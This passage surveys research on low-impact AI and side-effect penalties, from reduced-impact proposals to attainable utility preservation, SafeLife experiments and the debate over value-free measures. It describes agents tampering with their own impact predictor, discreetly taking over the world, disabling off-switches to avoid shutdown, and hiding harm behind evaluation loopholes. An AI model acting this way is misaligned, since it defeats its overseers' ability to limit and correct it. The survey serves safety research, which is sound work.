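The remaining measure compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their spread and number of peaks, and not what happens in each world. The ordinary future is very uncertain, whereas an AI that pushes hard towards one goal would probably concentrate most of the probability on a few outcomes.

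The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over all worlds w,

P(w | off) × log [ P(w | off) / P(w | on) ]

The formula doesn't work here because P(w | on) is zero in every world where the gas blocks the signal. Dividing by zero makes the total infinite even if the AI does nothing, so the total can't be used to distinguish a harmless AI from a disastrous one.

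Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a divergence that stays finite, but do not settle on one. A simple example is the sum of squared differences. Suppose that without the AI there are 1,000 equally likely worlds, each with a probability of 0.001, and that none of these worlds can occur with the AI. The sum is then the squares of all the probabilities in both distributions. An AI that also leaves 1,000 equally likely worlds scores 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, while an AI that forces a single outcome scores 1.001. But an AI that conquers the planet and leaves 1,000 equally likely ways of running it also scores 0.002. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the danger that a future could have the right shape and still serve only the AI's goal.

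### Letting the useful part through

All of these measures can penalise an AI for succeeding, because news that it has done something useful may affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. Lowering λ until the AI acts is risky, and there may be no setting at which it does something useful and nothing dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to specify which effect they will allow.

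The simplest exemption covers a message. Let O be the AI's message, such as the coordinates for aiming a laser at an asteroid. If the start signal fails, a random device types a message instead, so that O is possible in both cases. The penalty becomes

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on, O) − P(V | off, O)|

Both worlds now contain the same message and whatever people do with it. The laser destroys the asteroid in both, so saving the Earth adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, that still adds to R, because the random device would not have made those copies.

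Daniel Dewey found a mistake in Armstrong's first version. A random device has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular 20-bit message, so anyone who saw the correct coordinates and knew that the start signal had failed would suspect that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. The "off" world would then contain a running AI. Armstrong fixed this by specifying that the random device itself produced the message.

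Even this may not be enough for long messages. The chance of typing a given kilobyte at random is about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶, and a commenter argued that the AI would think it more likely that aliens had rigged the device. It would then calculate its impact from a very odd picture of the world. Shorter messages make this less likely.

The paper acknowledges that the exemption does not make the message itself safe. A blueprint could contain a hidden flaw, and people who follow an AI's instructions can change the world as much as a robot can. Armstrong answers in *Reduced impact AI* that the message is then the only unsafe part, so people can concentrate their precautions on it, for example by accepting only coordinates.

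A reader asked how this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single output, and Armstrong admitted that there was little difference so far. Another reader said the proposal had one advantage, because a more capable AI is harder to keep in a box but better at keeping its own impact low, if that is its goal.

For some jobs, designers can avoid exempting the whole message. Suppose that an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and that a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock later beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement A. Without the AI, its probability is 1 in 1,000. The penalty now compares only worlds in which the owners make the announcement:

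R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on, A) − P(V | off, A)|

If the AI can pick the winner 90% of the time, it makes success 900 times as likely, and none of that increase counts as impact. In the "off" worlds, the stock did well for ordinary reasons and the device happened to choose it. An AI that only foresees the winner leaves the world looking much like those worlds. If it sabotages the other 999 companies, the world looks very different from them, and R is high. The announcement must not be the AI's goal, because the AI could then force the owners to make it.

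Armstrong and Levinstein call this AI a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of a result that people might have reached anyway. It can only be used for results that have a reasonable chance without it, so that the comparison world is fairly normal. A chance of one in 1,000 may be enough, but a world in which a random device types out a cure for cancer is too strange for the comparison. The formula also ignores worlds in which the tip fails, so it doesn't restrain the AI there. Designers would need a second comparison for those worlds.

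### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong felt that exempting a message was a kind of cheating, and his *high impact from low impact* (2015) proposes an alternative. In the paper's example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser can destroy it if given the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the planet is an enormous impact, so two AIs, Alice and Bob, supply one coordinate each.

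Alice's objective covers only the case in which Bob is off. The laser then has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate without having much impact. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

Designers can make Alice act as if Bob is off without giving her a false belief. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* (2015) shows that changing how much an agent cares about a case can have the same effect on its choices as changing how likely it thinks the case is. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that Bob is on. Giving the right coordinate earns 1 point, saving the Earth brings a penalty of 100, and doing nothing scores 0. If Bob is on, the right coordinate saves the Earth, so its expected score is 0.99 × (1 − 100) + 0.01 × 1 = −98, and an ordinary low-impact AI would do nothing. If the designers multiply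 every score in the "Bob is on" case by zero, the expected score becomes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and Alice prefers to answer. The method assumes that Alice can't affect whether Bob is on.

Eleven days after proposing the scheme, Armstrong described a critical flaw in *high impact from low impact continued*. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice doesn't care what happens if Bob is on, even though Bob is in fact on. Armstrong tentatively proposes requiring that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output be unable to tell that Bob's status had mattered. The robot would then probably behave the same way in both cases. The paper adds that the scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can meet. Each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, so its behavior would be unpredictable.

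Alice also plans for a future in which the asteroid strikes, and a commenter pointed out that this hides any harm that would come after the strike. Alice could raise money for more computers through a Ponzi scheme, selling only to people who won't want their money back before then. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) gives a later version of the example in which the asteroid might miss, so some of the futures Alice considers would include the collapse of the scheme.

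Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe program that only solves mathematical problems could find the coordinates. But if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, its "correct" coordinate may affect the world through some mechanism nobody intended.

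### Using power to keep the penalty down

Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 post, arguing that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would probably exert a great deal of power. In one example, an AI's answer to a question leads a researcher to break up with a partner. The AI then goes to great lengths to reunite them, because they would have stayed together if it had never run. An AI might try as hard to undo any small effect that grows over time, including its effects on the weather.

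Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a cap on the task reward would deter such plans, as long as every massive intervention incurs a penalty above the cap and some useful plan incurs a penalty smaller than its reward. Armstrong suggested basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize control of the world and avoid the penalty by undoing the changes afterwards.

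A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) raised a similar objection, imagining an AI that makes one paperclip and then quietly takes over the universe so that nobody finds out. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on the AI's own predictions, and the AI can't plan a takeover without predicting it. This reply works only if the takeover makes a large difference to R, and the reader doubted that a discreet one would.

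Christiano defended only a modest version, which would measure effects outside a sealed box over the next hour. After 30 minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read once the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether this was more than an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output and runs on a computer that someone then blows up. Christiano agreed that it was just a formal way of telling an AI to stay in its box, and doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious goal was possible.

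### Work that another AI would have done

Suppose two AIs share the job of draining a lake, and either would drain it alone if the other were off. Each measures its impact by comparing the actual world with one in which only it is off. The lake ends up empty in both worlds, so each AI calculates an impact of about zero, even though they drained the lake together.

Engineers can create the same problem by accident. If the start signal fails, they will probably try again, so the "off" world will soon contain the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein note that designers would need a way to stop the AI from taking these later attempts into account.

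An AI can't easily exploit the problem by building its own helper. The helper wouldn't exist if the AI had never started, so everything the helper does counts as a difference between the two worlds. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about the coarse variables, which describe the state of the world regardless of who changed it.

For groups of AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the others, as in the laser example. This reveals their joint impact when either AI could do the job alone. An AI that ignores the case in which its partner is on will compare an empty lake with a full one, so its impact is no longer zero. But when the job needs both AIs, as with the laser, indifference lets them have a large impact together while each counts its own as small.

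Indifference also does not obviously help when a thousand AIs each take a thousandth of a river's water, because each AI's share is small whether or not it considers the others. The paper calls indifference a patch and states a preference for a proof that no other problems remain. People stop patching a design when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

### A penalty the agent calculates itself

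Because R depends on the agent's own forecasts, the agent could cheat by altering its predictor. If the predictor forecast the same future in both cases, R would be zero whatever the agent did.

One reply is that an agent committed to low impact wouldn't want to do this, because the altered agent might have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this fully reassuring. They expect agents to try to change goals that depend on something other than the state of the world, and R is such a goal. Naiff and Goel think the incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with an ordinary reward signal, since changing an agent's model of the world can also help it achieve things in the real world. They found little research on the problem for low-impact agents.

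In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong proposes writing the predictor's code into the definition of the penalty R, so that the penalty would depend on what that exact program would output, even if the agent had replaced its own copy. He warns against defining the predictor as "the output of that box over there", because an agent can tamper with a box.

An agent that can't change the predictor's code might still change the data that go into it, for example by altering how it processes camera images before the predictor receives them. Freezing the code also prevents the predictor from improving. If the agent later learns to forecast better, it could choose plans whose harmful effects it can foresee but the old predictor can't.

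## Proposals that compare what the agent could still achieve

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables require designers to choose which features of the world to compare. Starting in 2018, several researchers tried to avoid that choice by comparing what the agent could still do. For example, a robot that moves a vase to another table can move it back, but if it breaks the vase, it can never put flowers in it again. A measure of lost abilities therefore gives breaking the vase a higher score than moving it, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases are fragile or that people like them.

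In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues argue that an agent which keeps its abilities leaves designers time to correct a wrong reward. If a factory robot wrecks an expensive machine, correcting its reward afterwards is too late, because the robot can no longer make what the machine was used to produce. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue the right goal, even before anyone has told it what that goal is.

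This might work because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a wrecked machine hinders every goal that needs something it could make. An agent that stays able to pursue many randomly chosen goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one too.

### Three baselines

Comparing what the agent can achieve also requires a baseline state, and Krakovna and colleagues test three. Suppose the agent has taken ten steps. The *starting state* is the world before any of them. *Inaction from the start* is how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing throughout. *One-step inaction*, which the papers call stepwise inaction, is how the world would be now if the agent had taken the same first nine steps and then done nothing on the tenth.

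Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something different about why the surroundings suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that they suit people exactly as they are, so even a clock's moving hands count as a change. Inaction from the start assumes that they suit people if left to run undisturbed. One-step inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging them in response to what the agent does.

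Using the starting state as the baseline leads to interference, such as taking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi grid, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish, so only the penalty gives it a reason to interfere. If the baseline is either kind of inaction, the customer eats the dish there too, and the agent gains nothing by taking it.

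Using inaction from the start as the baseline leads to offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the belt. In the vase grid, the agent earns 50 points for the rescue. The vase breaks in the baseline, so from then on the agent is penalized at every step for the difference, as long as the rescued vase stays whole. If a run lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 5, and the penalty is 2 points a step, the agent loses 32 points by leaving the vase safe. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps its 50 points and avoids most of that penalty.

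One-step inaction removes this incentive. The agent receives a penalty for moving the vase only at the step when it moves it, because at the next step the vase is already off the belt in the baseline.

Naiff and Goel worry most about offsetting over long periods, because people may have made decisions that depend on a change the agent made long ago. Over short periods, offsetting can be welcome, as when a robot going out for groceries closes the door behind it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent picks a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same number of steps. The agent would then tidy up after itself during those steps but have no reason to undo older changes. It would still miss any damage that appears later.

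### From reachable states to attainable goals

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is simply the best chance of ever getting there.

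The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, depends only on how easily the agent could get back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

This jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, however small. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every state the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the "max" ignores states that have become easier to reach. For example, suppose a robot can stand in two places in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Breaking it makes two of them unreachable, so with γ = 1 the measure is 2/4, or 0.5.

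The *attainable utility* measure replaces states with goals. V is the value of a state for a goal, meaning the discounted reward the agent could collect from there if it pursued that goal as well as possible. With a set 𝓡 of auxiliary goals, each written r, the measure is

d = (1/|𝓡|) × Σᵣ |Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(actual)|

Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 8 points on two auxiliary goals in the baseline, and 4 and 11 after its action. The differences are 6 and 3, so d, their average, is 4.5. A version that counted only losses would average 6 and 0, giving 3.

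Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility share a general form:

d = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual))

For relative reachability, x runs over states, every weight w is 1/|S|, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, x runs over auxiliary goals, every weight is 1/|𝓡|, and f takes the absolute value of the difference. Designers can mix these choices, for example by counting gains in relative reachability too. They could also give more weight to the states people care about, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback, but this would give up some of the independence from values that made the idea attractive.

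In *attainable utility preservation*, Turner and colleagues' full method, the agent compares an action a with doing nothing in the same state s:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / scale(s)

Qᵢ is the action's value for auxiliary goal i, and the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The formula uses one-step inaction as its baseline.

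### Damage that comes later

One-step inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a safe vase on the conveyor belt. At that step the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off, so the agent has lost hardly any ability. When the vase breaks a few steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the measure never penalizes the agent for it.

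Both groups of researchers handle this with *inaction rollouts*. The agent simulates doing nothing for several steps, once from the state its action leads to and once from the baseline state, and compares the two simulated futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps:

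rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the value of the state now, V₁ is its value after one step of doing nothing, and so on. Suppose the ability to use the vase is worth 1 until the vase breaks two steps from now, and 0 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the vase never breaks, the rollout value is 1. The difference of 0.81 goes into the penalty immediately.

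Rollouts need a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and an agent that does nothing while driving on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car is wrecked in the baseline anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but someone would have to define a similar safe default for every other task.

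### The first grid tests

The main experiments on these measures date from 2018 to 2020. They used small agents trained from scratch in simple games, before language models worked as agents.

Krakovna and colleagues compared 24 combinations of baseline and deviation measure. These covered unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, with and without discounting of distant states, and counting either only losses or all changes. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs of a grid, exploring gradually less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers repeated this with 20 random seeds and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

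| Baseline | Sushi grid | Vase grid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's dish | Leaves the rescued vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish alone | Usually puts the vase back on the belt |
| One-step inaction, with rollouts | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe |

The table describes relative reachability and attainable utility. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either measure scored 0 in the sushi grid. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 there and 0.98 in the vase grid, so a badly chosen penalty caused harm that an agent without one mostly avoided.

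On the vase grid, relative reachability avoided offsetting even with inaction from the start as the baseline, if it counted only losses and did not discount for distance. An agent holding a rescued vase can still break it, so it has lost access to nothing. With discounting, the agent is penalized slightly because the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and this is enough to make it put the vase back. Unreachability without discounting also passed on the vase grid, but it failed with every baseline on another grid, where the agent had to push a box out of its way.

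The way the researchers chose λ limits what these results prove. For each combination, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score on the desired behaviour, a score hidden from the agent. This shows that a good setting exists for the better combinations, but a designer who already had the hidden score would have little need for an impact measure.

### Why gains in ability count too

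Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve things to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so avoiding shutdown, for example by hiding in the factory, increases its abilities compared with the baseline. A measure that counts only losses gives this a penalty of zero. If the measure also counts gains, hiding is one of the most heavily penalised things the agent can do, because staying on affects almost every goal.

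Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a grid with an off-switch. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, and left the switch alone if it counted all changes. Naiff and Goel add that penalizing gains discourages an agent from gathering power or improving itself, although an agent may get around the penalty by building another agent.

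Counting all changes in what the agent could achieve also penalizes useful gains. A robot that mends a broken machine can do more than before, so it gets a penalty for the repair. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting all changes can do more to hold an agent back from improving its surroundings than counting only losses does.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five grids. The agent could do a different kind of damage in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Reaching the goal, or rescuing the vase, earned 1 point, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the damage. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1.

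The full method, with a perfect model and rollouts nine steps long, behaved well in all five. The versions with one part changed failed in the ways the theory predicts:

- Counting only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch.
- With inaction from the start, it put the vase back.
- With the starting state as baseline, it blocked the pallet and also disabled the off-switch.

A version that learned without a model, and so without rollouts, also failed the off-switch grid, because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, or the run ends. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the paper's γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an action's value is calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from the next step on,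 and it would then disable the switch at the last moment. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. With a rollout, the agent does nothing for both steps and is switched off, so the penalty is about 250.

Relative reachability, as first published, failed the off-switch and vase grids. But Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used one-step inaction and penalized gains, so the experiment mainly supports those two choices. Attainable utility also requires less computation. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, or a million pairs in a world with 1,000 states, while attainable utility needs one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

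The most surprising result was that five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If the agent's abilities didn't rise and fall together, the researchers would have expected to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that happened to protect it. This supports the idea behind the method, but only in worlds with dozens of states, where pushing a crate into a corner rules out a large share of what the agent could do.

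### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives a similar measure from a simple idea. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore gets a bonus for remaining able to do an unknown next task:

bonus(s) = λ × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and the paper makes all tasks equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ to the power of Nᵢ(s), where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to that task's state. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, the assumed chance that the current task stops at any given step. Here λ is the weight on a bonus instead of a penalty.

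In this form the bonus encourages interference, and the paper gives an exact test for this incentive. The test sets the reward for the current task to zero, so the agent has only the bonus to pursue. If the agent can then score higher than it would by following the default policy, such as doing nothing, it has an incentive to interfere.

In an example world with two states, a dish is either whole or eaten. If the agent does nothing, a person eats the dish, which can't be undone. The agent can instead keep stopping the person. It does better by stopping them whenever F(whole) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(eaten), where F is the probability that a future task needs the dish in that state. With γ = 0.99, the agent will interfere unless a future task that needs an eaten dish is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs a whole dish.

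The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the default policy. For each future task, both set off for the target, and the bonus counts only when both have arrived:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ to the power of max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

Here s′ is the baseline state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the imaginary agent is five steps from the target. If the real agent is two steps away, the task counts for 0.9⁵, or 0.59, just as it would at five steps. If the real agent is eight steps away, the task counts for 0.43. The agent gets no extra reward for being closer to the target than the imaginary agent, so it has no reason to save the dish. In a deterministic world, this proves that there is no incentive to interfere, and the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

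The result is weaker when events are random. For example, if a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not interfere in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and an average over both is not enough. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but the paper leaves open how to do this in the real world.

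The paper also goes back to inaction from the start, because rollouts don't fix one-step inaction completely. For example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With one-step inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because in the simulated future it does nothing more and the door stays open. It gets this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so it has no reason to close the door. With inaction from the start, the agent never leaves the house in the baseline and the vase stays whole, so closing the door avoids a penalty.

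Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, and a baseline that encourages it also encourages the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The paper proposes changing the task reward to prevent this. If the agent earns a point for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses points by putting the vase back. This is reasonable to ask of designers, since they have to specify the task anyway. But the measure then no longer prevents bad offsetting by itself, and if a designer rewards the act of rescue instead of its result, the agent will again have an incentive to put the vase back.

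The researchers tested the bonus with 10 sampled future tasks at a time. They set λ to the highest value that still let the agent earn the full reward for its current task. This is fairer than the tuning in the earlier tests because it doesn't use the hidden score. In the sushi grid, the agent took the dish in every run without the default comparison and in none with it.

In a game with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no bonus reached the coins faster by pushing both boxes into places where they were permanently stuck. An agent that earned a bonus only for being able to return to the starting state did the same, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible. The future-task agent did not get either box stuck.

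The computer ran out of memory when calculating exact values for a game with three boxes and three coins, so a small neural network estimated them instead. This reduced the damage from 3 boxes per run to 1.04. On the two-box game, the same network damaged an average of 0.53 boxes per run, compared with 0 for the exact method. The formula worked well in these games, but it gave less protection when the agent had to estimate the values.

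### A larger world

*SafeLife* is a game designed to test side effects on a larger scale. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a fragile pattern just by walking past it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before they could be used in such large, changing worlds.

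*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to the game SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could not learn to pursue goals that assign a random number to each one. The paper used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, and trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

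The tasks were to build patterns of grey cells in marked places or to remove red cells. The reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They compared the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
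|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state did better than this on side effects in two of the three tasks where little changed by itself. But it reduced the agent's reward, usually to nothing where yellow cells kept appearing. One would expect this from a starting-state baseline in a changing world.

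This result is stronger evidence than the grid results, because nobody designed the auxiliary goal to protect green cells and the researchers tuned their settings on only one of the tasks. In the main comparison, they tested agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, which went up to a new level for every run, but even the worst version of the method caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent.

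It is still unclear why the method worked. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals gave better protection. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but four or eight worked poorly, which surprised the researchers. An auxiliary goal made from a random combination of pixels almost halved side effects in the task with yellow cells but did little in the other tasks. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the damage. If so, adding more goals should not hurt unless the agent learns them badly. λ also had to be set carefully, because the agent stopped moving at values above 0.5. Without an explanation, a designer can't tell in advance how many goals a new environment needs or which ones will work.

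### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

An agent in the real world rarely knows its exact state, as the formulas above assume. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that have only beliefs about it. The penalty becomes the average change in what the agent expects each auxiliary function to score:

d = (1/k) × Σᵢ |E[uᵢ] before the action − E[uᵢ] after the action|

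One of the k functions might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent is 90% sure that the switch works and an action would reduce this to 40%, that function contributes a difference of 0.5. Nayebi makes this penalty one of five terms in strict order of priority, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. Because the task reward has a limit, it can never outweigh the terms above it. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game lets people switch the agent off. But the best policy in that game is always to wait for a person's decision, so the proof does little to show how well an agent with the impact term would choose between a careful and a careless way of doing a job.

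A different problem arises when the default course of events is terrible. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) build grids based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. They add a penalty for side effects, based on random auxiliary goals, and a reward for improving the situation of others, which the agent judges by imagining itself in their place.

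In a grid with an empty vat in the way, 99.5% of vats survived with the penalty alone, compared with 3.8% without it. When a person was inside the vat, an agent with neither term rescued them 98.7% of the time, simply because the vat stood on its shortest path. Adding the penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent now walked round the vat. With both terms, the rate was 99.8%. Tong and colleagues' second term fixes the problem by giving the agent a reason to care about the person, which an impact measure was meant to make unnecessary.

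*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly when evaluating a finished model, and less often in training. Some systems block actions that are hard to reverse while the agent runs, which is a rough form of reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models or any other critic.

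Several recent papers question whose abilities the measure should protect. *Be Considerate* (2021) described the future-task bonus as resting on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) says the same of attainable utility preservation. Such a measure can miss cases where other people lose abilities and the agent does not. If a robot locks a family out of their house and keeps the key, it can still reach every room, so a measure of its own lost abilities may barely change. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes to protect a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of AI agents that increasingly depend on one another. It sets out a research programme, with small models to start from, but not a finished measure.

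Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest in this direction. For each person and each goal that person might have, they calculate the discounted probability that the person achieves it, which they call a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. The calculation uses a model of how people actually behave, so an option someone would never manage to use counts for little. A person who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and one with four such goals has 2 bits. The total gives most weight to the people with the least power, so an AI can't fully make up for one person's large loss by giving more power to somebody else.

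In the locked-house example, the family's power falls at once. The AI doesn't have to know what anyone actually wants, only how people would act if they had various goals. But Heitzig and Potham's AI tries to increase human power rather than just avoid reducing it, so it has a reason to keep changing the world when an agent with an impact penalty would stop. Their results so far are proofs and worked examples, with experiments to follow in a companion paper.

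## The objection that no measure is value-free, safe and useful at once

Rohin Shah, whom Turner credits with the later list of three requirements, doubts that any impact measure can have all the properties its designers want. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Shah names three that are hard to combine: the measure does not depend on human values, it blocks every catastrophic plan, and it leaves the AI able to do useful work. Any two are possible together. A penalty that forbids everything is value-free and safe, a penalty of zero is value-free and useful, and a measure built on a full account of what people want could be safe and useful but not value-free.

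Shah has not proved that the three properties conflict, and does not think the argument is strong enough that everyone should accept it. But Shah wants anyone who proposes a new measure to explain why the argument fails for that measure.

Shah asks only that the measure, by itself, rule out human extinction and still permit most of what people already used AI for in 2018. Even this may be too much to ask of a value-free measure. One example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. If people had cared enormously about staying better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the computers, the board and the moves would have been the same. A value-free measure has to give AlphaGo the same number in both cases, so it either permits a catastrophe in the imaginary world or forbids a harmless program in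 the real one.

This argument shows only that no value-free measure suits every set of values people might have had. A value-free measure could still suit the values people actually have, which is all that designers need. Turner therefore asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and had not yet seen one.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, gives a reason to expect this problem in the real world too. Even the heat from a running computer eventually changes the weather, which changes whom people meet and which children they have, so a measure that registers everything will rate every useful action as having an enormous impact. To ignore such changes, the measure needs a description of the world close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Filan suspects that designers could get such a description only with the kind of human input that would teach an AI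 values, in which case they could drop the penalty. He calls this more an impression than a belief. Shah has cited his argument as an example of the intuition behind the three-way conflict.

### A penalty that forbids everything

Shah also made up a deliberately bad measure that meets most of Turner's list. Suppose that the task utility, the agent's score for its job, is never above 1, and that doing nothing scores 0. The measure gives inaction an impact of 0 and every other policy an impact of 2. With λ = 1, the best total that any active policy can reach is

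1 − 2 = −1

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent always does nothing.

This measure requires no information about human values, and it works in any environment where doing nothing is possible. The agent never resists shutdown, because resisting is an action. It never puts a rescued vase back on the belt or leaves a dangerous job half finished. Before switching the agent on, its designers know how much impact it will have. The penalty takes almost no computing power to calculate.

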